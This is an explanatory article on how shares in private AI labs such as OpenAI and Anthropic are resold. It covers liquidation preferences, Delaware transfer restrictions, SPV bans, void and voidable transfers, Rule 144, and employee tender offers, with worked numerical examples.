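# How shares in private AI labs are resold, and who can see the buyers

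## What does it mean to own part of a private AI lab?

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, but people can still buy and sell them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has never listed, yet its employees and investors have sold billions of dollars' worth of its shares to other people. Holders of shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did the same for years before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The companies approved some of these sales. In others, the buyer invested through a pooled fund, a private contract or a crypto token, and the company could not easily tell who ended up with the investment. Investors' identities matter more for an AI lab than for most firms, because governments treat AI as strategic and a stake can bring influence and information as well as profit.

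### Common shares, preferred shares and the ledger

American start-ups generally pay staff partly in common shares, the ordinary kind, or in options and similar awards that turn into common shares over several years of work. Investment funds usually buy preferred shares, which come with privileges the fund negotiates. For much of its history before it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI gave staff "profit participation units", a contractual claim on profits, rather than stock.

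The liquidation preference is the privilege that most affects how much money shareholders receive. It lets preferred holders take a fixed sum, typically what they paid, before common holders receive anything from a sale or winding-up of the company. Suppose an engineer owns 1,000 common shares in a lab with 10 million shares. Eight million are common, and a fund bought the other two million, all preferred, for $100 million, or $50 each. Newspapers multiply $50 by 10 million and report that the company is worth $500 million, so the engineer's shares appear to be worth $50,000.

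Now a rival buys the lab for $300 million. The fund can take back its $100 million or convert to common shares and get a fifth of the price, $60 million, so it takes the $100 million. The common holders divide the remaining $200 million among eight million shares, and the engineer gets $25,000. If the rival had paid $1 billion, the fund would have done better by converting, and every share would have brought $100. If the price is $100 million or less, the engineer gets nothing. The price paid for preferred shares is therefore an unreliable guide to what common shares are worth, though the two values converge once a company is worth far more than its investors put in.

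In a funding round, the company creates new shares and keeps the proceeds, and every existing holder is left with a smaller percentage. In a secondary sale, an existing holder sells shares and the company raises no new money. Anthropic's initial public offering included both new and existing shares. The company sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer at $83, and existing holders sold the rest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Before fees, about $79 billion went to Anthropic and about $2 billion to the existing holders who sold.

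Companies track who owns their shares in two records. The stock ledger is the legal register of each issue and transfer of shares, listed by holder. The capitalization table, or cap table, lists who holds the company's shares and how many. It usually also includes options and other promises of future shares, so that investors can work out what percentage they will own once all those shares have been issued.

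### What 1,000 shares carry, and how it comes apart

The engineer's shares carry a claim to part of any dividend, part of the price if someone buys the company, or whatever a buyer will pay for the shares themselves. They normally also carry one vote each on matters such as electing directors and approving a merger. They give the engineer some right to information too. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets stockholders inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose, although many start-ups ask staff to waive that right. Large investors negotiate for more, such as regular accounts and sometimes a seat on the board.

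These can be separated. Suppose a friend pays the engineer $40,000 for a promise to hand over whatever the 1,000 shares eventually bring. The friend now bears any gain or loss on the shares, but the engineer still has the votes, receives whatever the company sends its stockholders, and appears in the ledger. If neither of them tells the company, its records don't change.

The engineer is the record holder, the person or entity listed in the ledger as owner. The friend is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately benefits from or controls the investment, whoever is listed in the ledger. Delaware law treats the ledger as the only evidence of who may vote at a stockholders' meeting, so for most everyday purposes the company can deal only with the record holder. This split is normal. Most shares in American listed companies are held in the name of a single nominee, Cede & Co., on behalf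 of brokers, who hold them for their customers. But because of the split, even a complete and accurate ledger may not show who owns a company in the sense that a board or a government might care about. When the record holder is a fund, the people who benefit may also be different from the person in control, since the investors collect most of the profit while a manager decides when to sell.

A company can separate the rights deliberately, by creating different classes of share. Anthropic took this unusually far when it listed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an IPO, set out five classes of common stock:

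| Class | Who holds it | Claim on money | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
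| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Because of the single Class F share, someone who bought every Class A share would still lose a general vote to the founders. That vote does not cover the directors whom the trust elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. Class N shares, which have no votes while a partner holds them, generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated third party. These terms apply to the listed company. Anthropic issued the Class F share only as the offering closed, so it did not exist when people were buying shares in the private company.

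### Why a market formed before any listing

Companies have traditionally gone public to raise money, but the labs found they could raise enormous sums privately. As Mowshowitz read the S-1, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion of it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one private round in March 2026. A company that can raise this much privately can delay listing, and so delay having to publish quarterly accounts. OpenAI was founded in 2015. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also owns an AI lab, was founded in 2002 and listed only in 2026. US law does require a private company to report publicly if it has too many record holders (2,000, or 500 who don't meet the wealth or income tests for "accredited" investors), but the count includes only names in the ledger and leaves out most staff who received their shares as pay.

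Employees and venture funds are less willing or able to wait. An engineer who takes much of their pay in shares may owe tax on them before being able to sell any, and can't use them to pay for a house. A venture fund has usually promised to return its own investors' money within about ten years. *IPO前再套现*, by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $7 billion of shares in August 2026 through a tender offer, an organised, time-limited offer to buy from many holders at one price.

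Many people also wanted a direct stake in an AI lab but had no exchange on which to buy one. By the summer of 2026 they far outnumbered the sellers, at least for Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, relayed brokers' accounts that almost no one was willing to sell. Some holders were probably waiting for a listing they expected within months, because Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Company rules on resale, which can stop even a willing holder from selling, reduced the supply further.

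### What the July 2026 prices measured

Dina cites Business Insider figures that put Anthropic's value on the secondary market at $1.2 trillion in July 2026 and OpenAI's at around $908 billion. Anthropic's price had risen 550% in a year. Its secondary-market value was $1 trillion three months earlier, and investors in its last private funding round, in May, valued it at $965 billion.

A broker calculates an implied valuation, such as $1.2 trillion, by multiplying the price of the few shares that changed hands by the total number of shares in existence. If a company has a billion shares and buyers pay $1,200 each for 50,000 of them, its implied valuation is $1.2 trillion, even though buyers spent only $60 million and bought 0.005% of the shares. The calculation assumes that the other 99.995% would sell for the same price, which they almost certainly would not if even a modest part of them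 came up for sale at once.

The few trades also overrepresent optimistic investors. On an exchange, an investor who thinks a stock is too expensive can borrow shares and sell them, which pushes the price down. This is nearly impossible with private shares, so the price mostly reflects the views of the most eager buyers. The trades also involve different assets. Buyers may get common shares, preferred shares, or an interest in a fund that charges fees on top, and a platform may mix completed sales with asking prices that no buyer has accepted. No rule requires the parties to publish any of this information.

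Anthropic priced its IPO at $1.5 trillion, and the stock opened 34% above that, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The opening price valued the company at roughly $2 trillion, so anyone who had actually obtained shares at the July price was well ahead on paper. That does not make $1.2 trillion an accurate estimate in July, since four months of news came between the two prices. Observers also disagreed about how to read the IPO price. Hürriyet Daily News called it higher than anticipated, while the Financial Times, as retold in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), compared it with an early expectation of $2 trillion.

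OpenAI's case is less clear. The August tender offer valued it at $852 billion, about 6% below the July figure, but OpenAI had planned that sale in March, so the price was partly out of date. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December, according to Faisal, it had cut the target to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion, and two investors thought it might have to list at a lower valuation. Funding-round valuations are also negotiated, and the July price, though it came from a thin market, may prove more accurate than the company's asking price.

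### Where the labs stood in December 2026

OpenAI was still private. In June it announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, and it at first expected to list within the year. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for* put the company's value at $852 billion at the time. In November its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Faisal's account gives the first half of 2027.

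Anthropic went public in an IPO that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record by the figures in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic said in its S-1 that there had been "no public market" for its Class A stock before the offering, which was true even though its shares had traded privately for years.

SpaceX set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion. It had by then merged with xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). An investor who wants a stake in xAI now also has to buy into SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX offered its shares at $135, and they closed at around $161 on the first day (Space Daily, *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut*, 2026). The opening price valued the company at $1.96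 trillion (WTOP News, *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire*, 2026).

Several smaller labs raised private money in 2025, and none appears to have gone public since. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion that year. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reached $12 billion, and the French company Mistral reached €11.7 billion.

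While a lab is private, a stake in it can change hands by any of these routes, which run roughly from those where the company knows most about the buyer to those where it knows least:

- a tender offer that the company runs or approves
- a private sale to a particular buyer, with the company's consent
- an interest in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that pools several people's money for one investment
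- a forward contract, which is a promise to deliver shares, or their value, at a later date such as after a listing
- tokenized exposure, a blockchain token whose issuer intends its value to follow the company's shares, with or without shares behind it

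## How can a company stop a shareholder from selling?

Shareholders can sell their stock to anyone by default, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Law Update*, and a corporation has less control over who joins it than a partnership or a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose members set most of its rules by contract. A corporation that wants to choose its owners has to restrict sales in advance, through a rule that complies with a statute.

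A company enforces a valid restriction on share sales mainly through its stock ledger. If a shareholder sells without permission, the company refuses to record the buyer, who then can't vote or receive dividends and has to sue to be treated as a shareholder. The outcome of the lawsuit depends on whether the restriction was lawful and whether it bound that buyer.

### What Delaware law allows

Section 202 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* governs restrictions on the shares of Delaware corporations. A company may put a restriction in its charter (the founding document it files with the state), in its bylaws (internal rules, which the board can often amend alone) or in an agreement with shareholders. The section permits several kinds:

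- a right of first refusal (ROFR), under which a holder must offer the shares to the company or another chosen party before selling to an outsider
- a consent requirement, under which the company or a class of its shareholders must approve the sale, the buyer, or the amount that anyone may own
- a ban on sales to, or ownership by, particular people or classes of people, provided that the choice of whom to ban is not "manifestly unreasonable"
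- an obligation on someone to buy the shares, or on the holder to sell them, including an automatic sale when some event occurs

A final clause adds any other lawful restriction, so the list is not exhaustive.

Courts must accept some purposes for restricting share sales as reasonable without further inquiry. These include keeping a tax or regulatory advantage and complying with American or foreign law. If a lab barred buyers to comply with foreign-investment rules, that purpose would probably qualify.

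A company that restricts sales for other purposes may have to justify the restriction. In *Capital Group v. Armour* (2005), an executive's wife claimed an interest, during their divorce, in company shares that the couple had put in a trust. The company argued that its restriction did not have to be reasonable. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, disagreed, but it upheld the restriction after examining it, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Declares Stock Transfer Restrictions Are Valid If They Are* (2005). The court accepted the company's purpose as valid, which was to limit its number of record holders so that it would not have to report publicly.

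The company must also give notice of the restriction, either by printing it conspicuously on the share certificate or, for shares that exist only as electronic records, by including it in a notice to the registered owner. The Delaware Code allows the company to send that notice within a reasonable time after the shares are issued or transferred. If the company does neither, the restriction binds only people who actually know about it.

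*Henry v. Phixios* (2017) settled when a shareholder must know about a restriction for it to bind him. Henry had deferred most of his salary at Phixios, a small company, and accepted stock. After he demanded to see the company's books, it held a special meeting and revoked his shares, saying he had competed with it. His stock certificate did not mention that the company could do this, and he saw the shareholder agreement that allowed it only after he had acquired the stock. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Court Issues Opinion Offering Rare Interpretation Of Stock Transfer Restriction* (2017), the court held that Henry would have had to know of the restriction before acquiring the stock or agree to it later, by contract or by vote. Learning of it later did not bind him, so he kept his shares and won access to the documents.

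Section 202 also exempts shares issued before a restriction was adopted, unless their holder agrees to the restriction or votes for it. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example received 600 shares in 2022 and 400 in 2025, and the company banned resales in 2024. If the engineer voted against the ban, it covers only the 400 later shares, even if 90% of the votes were in favor.

Companies can narrow this gap by requiring staff to agree to the new rule as a condition of their next share award. They can also include a term in the first award that the employee accepts the bylaws as later amended. But an employee could reply that *Phixios* requires assent to the restriction itself, and a blanket promise made years earlier is weak evidence of that.

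### Would a ban on SPVs hold up?

Anthropic (2026) said in February, while it was still private, that its bylaws restricted transfers of both common and preferred stock, and that it did not let SPVs acquire any. Section 202 clearly allows a company to put such a rule in its bylaws, but the section's other conditions need more thought.

SPVs can plausibly count as a "class of persons", because the law generally treats companies and partnerships as persons. The company has a sensible reason for excluding them, since its ledger would not show whose money is in them. The ban's weak point is how it defines an SPV, because a family's estate-planning company and a venture firm's single-purpose fund may both have the same legal form. A company that allowed a favored investor's SPV but used the ban to block an employee's would also invite a challenge. Even so, the ban only has to avoid being "manifestly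 unreasonable", which is a lenient standard.

Delaware courts have allowed much harsher rules. The Court of Chancery upheld a country club's bylaw that took back a member's shares when the membership ended, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website. The same bylaw barred members from selling their shares, with narrow exceptions such as a single transfer between spouses, and the club printed the restriction on its share certificates, according to the copy of the opinion on Justia. A country club is very different from an AI lab, but the case suggests that a near-total ban on sales can be upheld when every shareholder has had clear notice of it.

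Notice and timing are therefore more likely to cause trouble than the ban itself. A web page is good evidence that a company has a rule, but not that a particular SPV manager read it before buying. The company is safer if it also sent the formal notice to the seller, or if the sale contract mentions the bylaws. Anthropic's notice gives no date for the bylaw. Under section 202, the ban would not cover an early investor's shares issued before it was adopted, unless the investor had voted for it or signed an agreement containing it. An older consent requirement might still cover those shares, and a board with the power to approve each buyer can reject every SPV.

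### A first refusal, step by step

A ROFR lets the company, or someone it favors, take the outsider's place in a deal. Section 202 requires only that the right be exercisable "within a reasonable time" and leaves the rest to the company. Suppose the engineer finds an outsider who will pay $45 a share for all 1,000 shares, or $45,000. Under a fairly typical set of terms, the sale would go like this:

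| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The engineer sends the company a notice with the buyer's name, the number of shares, the price and the other terms |
| 1–30 | The company may buy the shares for $45 each |
| 31–45 | If the company has not bought them, the fund that holds the preferred shares may do so at the same price |
| 46–105 | If neither has bought them, the engineer may sell to the original buyer for $45 or more |
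| 106 onward | If the sale has not closed, the engineer must start again with a new notice |

The engineer receives $45,000 whoever buys the shares. If the company buys them, it normally retires them or holds them itself. That leaves 9,999,000 of the original 10 million shares in other hands, so everyone else's percentage rises very slightly. If the fund buys them, its holding goes from 20% to 20.01%. The company can also choose the new owner without spending its own money by assigning its right to an investor it likes, since section 202 allows the first offer to go to "any other person".

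If nobody uses the right, the sale goes ahead, but only on the terms in the notice. If the buyer negotiates the price down to $40, the engineer has to offer the shares to the company again at $40. Otherwise a seller could deter the company with an inflated price and then sell to the outsider for less.

A right of first refusal (ROFR) can lower prices even when nobody exercises it. Suppose an outside buyer thinks the shares are equally likely to be worth $60 or $30, and offers the average, $45. The company knows the true value from its own accounts. If the shares are worth $60, the company matches the offer and the outsider gets nothing. If they are worth $30, the company lets the sale through and the outsider loses $15 a share. An outsider who understands this will offer about $30 or make no offer. Real companies are less well informed than this and often short of cash, which weakens the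 effect but doesn't eliminate it.

A company can use a right of first refusal (ROFR) to block a sale only if it, or investors it finds, can pay for the shares. OpenAI staff sold $7 billion of shares in August 2026. To keep outsiders from buying in a sale that size, a company with only a ROFR would have to come up with $7 billion or find investors willing to spend it. Gifts have no price to match, so the rules usually deal with them separately.

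### Why consent is stronger

A board with a consent right can block the same sale without buying the shares or finding another buyer, and section 202 sets no deadline for its answer. If the board refuses, the engineer keeps the 1,000 shares and does not receive the $45,000. Consent is therefore a much better tool for a company that wants to keep out a particular owner, but it is much worse for an employee who needs money.

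A court can review whether the restriction is reasonable, as one did in *Capital Group*, and directors must use their powers in good faith for the benefit of the company. A board can easily defend blocking a sale to keep a foreign rival from becoming a shareholder, but it would have a much harder time defending a refusal meant to punish an employee who has joined a competitor. The employee would still have to prove that motive and pay for the lawsuit.

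Companies often adopt both rights and sometimes add a penalty. Capital Group's agreement required prior written consent and let the company buy back shares at a formula price if they passed to an unauthorized person, according to Delaware Litigation's *Stock Restrictions Upheld* (2005). If that price is well below what outsiders would pay, the threat of a buyback may deter a seller more than the risk of a canceled sale.

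### Void and voidable transfers

Suppose the engineer sells the 1,000 shares to an SPV without the consent that the bylaws require. The company finds out but doesn't object for two years, and sends the SPV shareholder notices during that time. Whether the company can then reject the sale may depend on whether the transfer was void or voidable.

A voidable transfer stands until a court sets it aside, and the SPV can raise equitable defenses based on how the company behaved. It might argue acquiescence (the company knew about the sale and acted as if it accepted it), ratification (the company approved the sale afterward) or laches (the company waited unreasonably long to object).

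The law treats a void transfer as if it never happened, so traditionally nothing the company did could make it valid. The engineer still owns the shares, so neither the SPV nor anyone it sold them to owns them, and any vote the SPV cast is open to question.

Much of the modern Delaware law on this comes from disputes about LLCs. In *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018), a maker of metal payment cards tried to escape a contract that required it to pay a sales company a 15% commission, even on a lucrative Amazon order the sales company had not won. CompoSecure argued that it had never obtained the internal approvals its LLC agreement required. The Delaware Supreme Court held that breaching the agreement's clause on related-party transactions made the contract only voidable, and that the parties had ratified it by their conduct, according to Justia's *Composecure, L.L.C. v. Cardux, LLC, et al* (2018).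 Another clause declared certain unapproved acts "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". The court said that if this clause applied, its wording would override the usual rule, and the contract would be void and could not be ratified. The lower court later found that the clause did not apply, so the contract survived.

The next case, *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC* (Justice Valihura, 2023), involved a transfer to an SPV. Greg Holifield, a co-founder of the water-recycling company XRI, needed a $3.5 million loan for another business. XRI's majority owner, Morgan Stanley, would not let him pledge his XRI units as security. His lawyers instead had him move the units into Blue, an SPV he owned, and give the lender a right to the proceeds of any later sale of the units. XRI's agreement allowed transfers to an owner's own entity, but only if the owner got nothing in return. The trial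 court found that Holifield had made the transfer to get the loan, so the exception did not apply and the transfer was void.

XRI had the full loan documents by April 2019 and then did nothing for eighteen months. It declared the transfer invalid only after Holifield had defaulted on a separate $10.6 million loan from XRI and it wanted to take the units. They were worth $40 million to $50 million more than he owed. The trial judge, Vice Chancellor Laster, found that XRI had acquiesced and said he would have upheld the transfer if he could. But the LLC agreement made unauthorized transfers "void", and under *CompoSecure* he had to enforce that term. He urged the Supreme Court to change the rule. The court refused, reasoning that Delaware gives LLC members the widest possible freedom of contract.

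Laster thought that Holifield had acted reasonably and in good faith. Sidley's *For Delaware LLCs, Contractual Freedom Overrides Equitable Defenses* (2023) points out that the Supreme Court was not convinced the result was unfair, because Holifield had kept details of the loan from XRI. (Sidley represented XRI.) The court added that no special wording is needed to make a transfer incurably void, but that the word "void" alone will not always be clear enough. Sidley advises companies to add that they may not record a forbidden transfer on their books.

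### How the law changed in 2025 and 2026

Delaware's legislature has since undone much of the Holifield ruling. A 2021 amendment had already let an LLC approve a void act afterward, but the Supreme Court read it as covering the company's own acts and not a member's sale of units. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, in force since 1 August 2025, extended it to acts by any member and lets the people whose approval was necessary give it by "inaction, or acquiescence". On the same facts today, Holifield could argue that XRI's eighteen months of silence had ratified the transfer. The buyer cannot use the disputed units to approve its own purchase, because the Act treats those units as never transferred when determining whether the necessary people have consented.

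In June 2026, Vice Chancellor Laster wrote in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* that the legislature had "abrogated the concept of incurable contractual voidness". The word "void" in a contract is still a risk to a buyer. If the company objects promptly and keeps objecting, it has not ratified the transfer, and the transfer fails.

None of this applies directly to corporations, where the law is less clear. In *Genger v. TR Investors* (2011), a shareholder had transferred a corporation's stock in breach of a shareholder agreement. The Supreme Court found that the other side had never ratified the transfer, so it did not have to decide whether ratification could have made the transfer valid. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) describes a later case about newly issued stock in which the Court of Chancery also left open whether a breach of contract makes stock void or voidable.

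In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court took a more forgiving approach to corporations' own acts in *Moelis*, a case about an agreement that gave an investment bank's founder vetoes over its board. The court held that an improper corporate act is voidable rather than void if the corporation could have achieved the same thing lawfully (HSF Kramer, 2026). Applied to the engineer's sale, that reasoning favors the buyer, because the board could have made the sale valid by approving it.

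But a shareholder's sale is not an act of the corporation, and section 202 expressly lets a company enforce a valid restriction against the person who receives the shares. A note in Open Casebook gives the older view that a buyer who breaches a valid restriction gets neither legal nor equitable title. The reach of *Moelis* is also uncertain. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), it remains to be seen how courts will apply the distinction to bylaws that restrict how shareholders nominate directors. A corporation that objects quickly should win under either approach, but one that knows about a sale and ignores it for two years risks losing, even if its bylaws declare such sales void.

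### Why OpenAI's restructuring matters

OpenAI operated through an LLC, OpenAI Global, until October 2025, when a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, replaced it. Transfers of OpenAI equity before then therefore raise questions of LLC law, while later transfers of its stock raise questions under section 202.

OpenAI (2025) warned on 16 July 2025, about two weeks before the LLC amendment took effect, that any transfer without its written consent was void. *Holifield* was still the governing case. If OpenAI's LLC agreement used similarly clear language, a buyer of LLC interests then had almost no chance of succeeding with the argument that OpenAI had tolerated the sale. Since August 2025, a buyer can make that argument, at least where OpenAI knew about the transfer and did not object.

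OpenAI could reply that it had objected in public. In *Holifield*, XRI had sent letters reserving its rights. Laster dismissed them as "stock language" because XRI did nothing else, but the Supreme Court thought it reasonable for XRI to reserve its rights and wait. A general warning on a website is weaker evidence than a letter to a particular buyer, so the outcome would probably depend on what OpenAI knew about each deal.

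A company's legal form also affects whom a later restriction binds. In a corporation, section 202 protects shares issued before the restriction was adopted. In an LLC, the effect depends mainly on the agreement's amendment terms. If the agreement lets a manager or a majority change it, a new resale ban may bind members who opposed it. If the agreement does not address amendments, the default rule for LLCs formed since 2012 requires every member's approval.

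A company that converts from an LLC can attach restrictions to all its new shares on the day it issues them. But if an SPV's purchase of LLC interests was void and nobody ratified it, the conversion does not cure that defect, because the SPV had nothing to exchange for the new shares.

### Does a ban on transferring "any interest" reach a side deal?

In the earlier example, a friend paid the engineer $40,000 for the future proceeds of the 1,000 shares. Nobody has to ask the company to record such a deal, so the company cannot stop it by refusing to record it.

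Both labs wrote their restrictions with such deals in mind. Anthropic's notice covered its stock and "any interest" in it, and OpenAI's covered indirect transfers, pledges and "purported economic interests". Whether that language can block these deals is fairly unsettled.

Companies can cite *Capital Group Companies, Inc. v. Armour* to argue that transfer restrictions can cover indirect sales. The agreement in that case prohibited transferring ownership of the shares, or any interest in them, to anyone who was not an employee, according to Cohen, and the court applied it to both legal and beneficial interests. The Court of Chancery also found a breach in *Eureka VIII v. Niagara Falls Holdings* (2006), where an LLC member had indirectly passed its interest to a creditor. In *Holifield*, the trial court treated the SPV transfer and the loan as parts of a single deal, though the lawyers had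 carefully put them in separate documents. Companies can also argue that a consent requirement does little if a shareholder can sell every interest in the shares while remaining the registered owner.

The friend's best argument is that no shares have been transferred. Section 202 deals with transferring securities and with how much of them a person may own, and a promise to pay money in the future arguably involves neither. The next section of the same law, on takeovers, defines "owner" much more broadly and can include a person who merely has an agreement with the holder about buying, voting or selling the stock, but the legislature confined that definition to the takeover section. *Capital Group* also differs in an important way, because the wife claimed part of the shares themselves, while the friend claims only money from the engineer.

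*Holifield* came close to answering the question. The lender had a claim only on the proceeds after a sale, not on the units themselves. XRI argued that this arrangement broke a separate ban on encumbering the units, which means giving someone else rights over them. Laster called the point "close" but did not decide it, because the transfer to the SPV was already void for another reason.

The companies probably have the better argument against the engineer. Section 202 permits any other lawful restriction, and an employee who agrees not to sell the economic return has made an ordinary contractual promise. If the engineer breaks it, the company can seek damages or impose any penalty in the agreement. It is much less clear that the company can cancel the contract between the engineer and the friend, who may have promised the company nothing.

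Even if the restriction makes the deal ineffective against the company, the friend may have a claim against the engineer. In *Paul v. Chromalytics* (1975), a man had received a promissory note in breach of a ban on assigning it. A Delaware court held that he could not sue the company that owed the money, but could sue the person who had given him the note. The friend's $40,000 investment would then depend on the engineer's honesty and solvency as well as the lab's value.

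### The separate limits of securities law

Even with the company's approval, a seller must comply with federal securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, every sale of a security must either be registered with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Registration is impractical for an employee with 1,000 shares. The ordinary exemption for investors does not cover "underwriters", and the Act's definition of that word includes anyone who buys shares from a company in order to resell them to the public. Sellers of private shares therefore need a way to show that they are not underwriters.

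Shareholders usually rely on Rule 144 to resell shares without registering them. If a company does not file public reports, a shareholder who has no control over it can resell after owning the shares for a year. For an employee with stock options, the year normally starts when the employee exercises the options and pays for the shares, so someone who exercised last month may still have to wait, even after ten years at the company.

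Directors, senior executives and controlling shareholders face further conditions, including limits on how much they can sell in any three months and a requirement that current information about the company be public. Private companies rarely publish enough to meet that requirement, so the rule is of little use to these insiders.

Section 4(a)(7) of the Act, which Congress added in 2015, also permits resales, with no one-year wait. The class of shares must have been outstanding for at least 90 days, the buyer must be an accredited investor, and the seller may not advertise. If the company does not report publicly, the seller must also obtain certain information from the company, including two years of financial statements, and give it to the buyer. The company therefore has another quiet way to obstruct a sale, since an employee cannot meet this condition if it withholds its accounts. Lawyers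 also rely on an informal exemption for private resales, known as "section 4(a)(1½)", which combines principles from two parts of the Act.

These rules apply in addition to the company's own. If the engineer paid for the shares in March 2025 and sold them in June 2026, the sale could satisfy Rule 144 and still be void because the board had not approved it. A sale to a neighbor two months after the engineer got the shares could be illegal even if the board approved it. A buyer in an illegal unregistered sale generally has a year to demand the money back from the seller.

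Before recording a sale, a company commonly asks for a lawyer's opinion that an exemption applies and a written statement from the buyer that it is accredited and buying for itself. The statement gives the company some evidence about who the buyer is, but it depends on the buyer telling the truth.

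## How do employees and early investors sell with the company's approval?

Employees of a private lab mostly sell their shares through tender offers that the company organizes, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The company approves all the sales at once and waives any right of first refusal, so employees don't have to find buyers or ask for permission individually. It also decides almost everything else about the sale.

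### How a tender offer works

The company usually begins by finding buyers and agreeing on a price with them. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI staff planned to sell about $6 billion of shares to a group that included the venture firm Thrive Capital, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and the investment firm Dragoneer. The talks were at an early stage but already included a price. Employees typically don't take part in the negotiations. Once they see the terms, they choose whether to sell and how much.

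Companies often reuse the price from their latest funding round, since outside investors have just negotiated it, but they don't have to. OpenAI's 2025 plan valued the company at $500 billion, while a funding round still under way valued it at $300 billion.

News reports can give two different valuations for the same share price. A pre-money valuation multiplies the share price by the number of shares that existed before a funding round, and a post-money valuation also counts the new shares. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) used the pre-money figure. Anthropic then raised $30 billion, which made the post-money figure $380 billion. An employee who sold "at $350 billion" therefore got about the same price per share as an investor who bought in "at $380 billion".

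The company next decides who may sell. Anthropic required two years of service for its 2025 sale and one year for its 2026 sale. OpenAI required staff to have held their shares for two years before its October 2025 sale. Companies usually also cap how much each person can sell, which spreads the buyers' money among more people and leaves staff with a reason to care about the future share price.

Federal rules ordinarily require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, and the buyer must pay promptly once it closes. A company with publicly registered stock generally must open the offer to every holder of that class and pay them all the same price. A private company does not have to, so it can exclude former employees or cap their sales at a lower amount.

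In OpenAI's 2025 offer, staff had until the end of September to opt in, and the company expected to complete the sale in October, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. When a sale completes, the buyers pay, and the company withholds any payroll tax the sellers owe and records the new owners in its stock ledger. The buyers normally accept the same transfer restrictions as the sellers, so they need the company's permission to resell.

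### When staff offer more than the buyers want

Suppose the lab with 10 million shares holds a tender offer. An outside fund agrees to buy up to $6 million of stock at $50 a share, or 120,000 shares, and the lab caps each seller at $2 million, or 40,000 shares. An early employee who still works there wants to sell 100,000 shares, and another who has left wants to sell 60,000. The engineer and 69 colleagues each offer all 1,000 of their shares.

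The cap reduces the total from 230,000 shares to 150,000, which is still 30,000 more than the fund is buying. The lab can cut everyone by the same proportion, which is called proration. The fund is buying 80% of the 150,000, so the engineer sells 800 shares for $40,000 and keeps 200. Alternatively, the lab can let current staff sell first and guarantee that former employees can sell a smaller amount, say $400,000.

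| Seller | Shares offered | After the cap | Sold with proration | Sold with current staff first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early employee, still at the lab | 100,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Early employee who has left | 60,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| The engineer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 69 colleagues | 69,000 | 69,000 | 55,200 | 69,000 |
| Total | 230,000 | 150,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

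The former employee receives $1.6 million under proration and $500,000 if current staff have priority. The results also depend on whether the lab applies the cap before or after prorating. If it prorated the original 230,000 shares first, the engineer would sell about 520 shares, and the fund would get 12,000 fewer than it wanted.

OpenAI gave current employees priority over former ones when SoftBank bought shares in late 2024. According to Fortune (2024), SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, but $2 billion was eligible for sale, so as much as $400 million might have had no buyer. OpenAI let every eligible current employee sell up to $10 million. Former employees had the same maximum but were guaranteed only $2 million, so any shortfall would have fallen on them.

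If staff offer too few shares, buyers get less than they wanted. *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that this happened in Anthropic's 2026 sale, where some investors received their full allocation and others could spend only part of the money they had set aside. Whoever decides which investors get their full allocation has another chance to influence who owns the company.

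### What OpenAI's staff have sold

Wilson (2026), citing The Information in *AI liquidity*, reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, and that its employees had received more than $9 billion. About $8 billion of that came from two sales, SoftBank's purchase and the October 2025 sale, so the other six or more probably raised little more than $1 billion in total. In early 2024, Thrive led one of these other sales, which valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, according to the New York Times.

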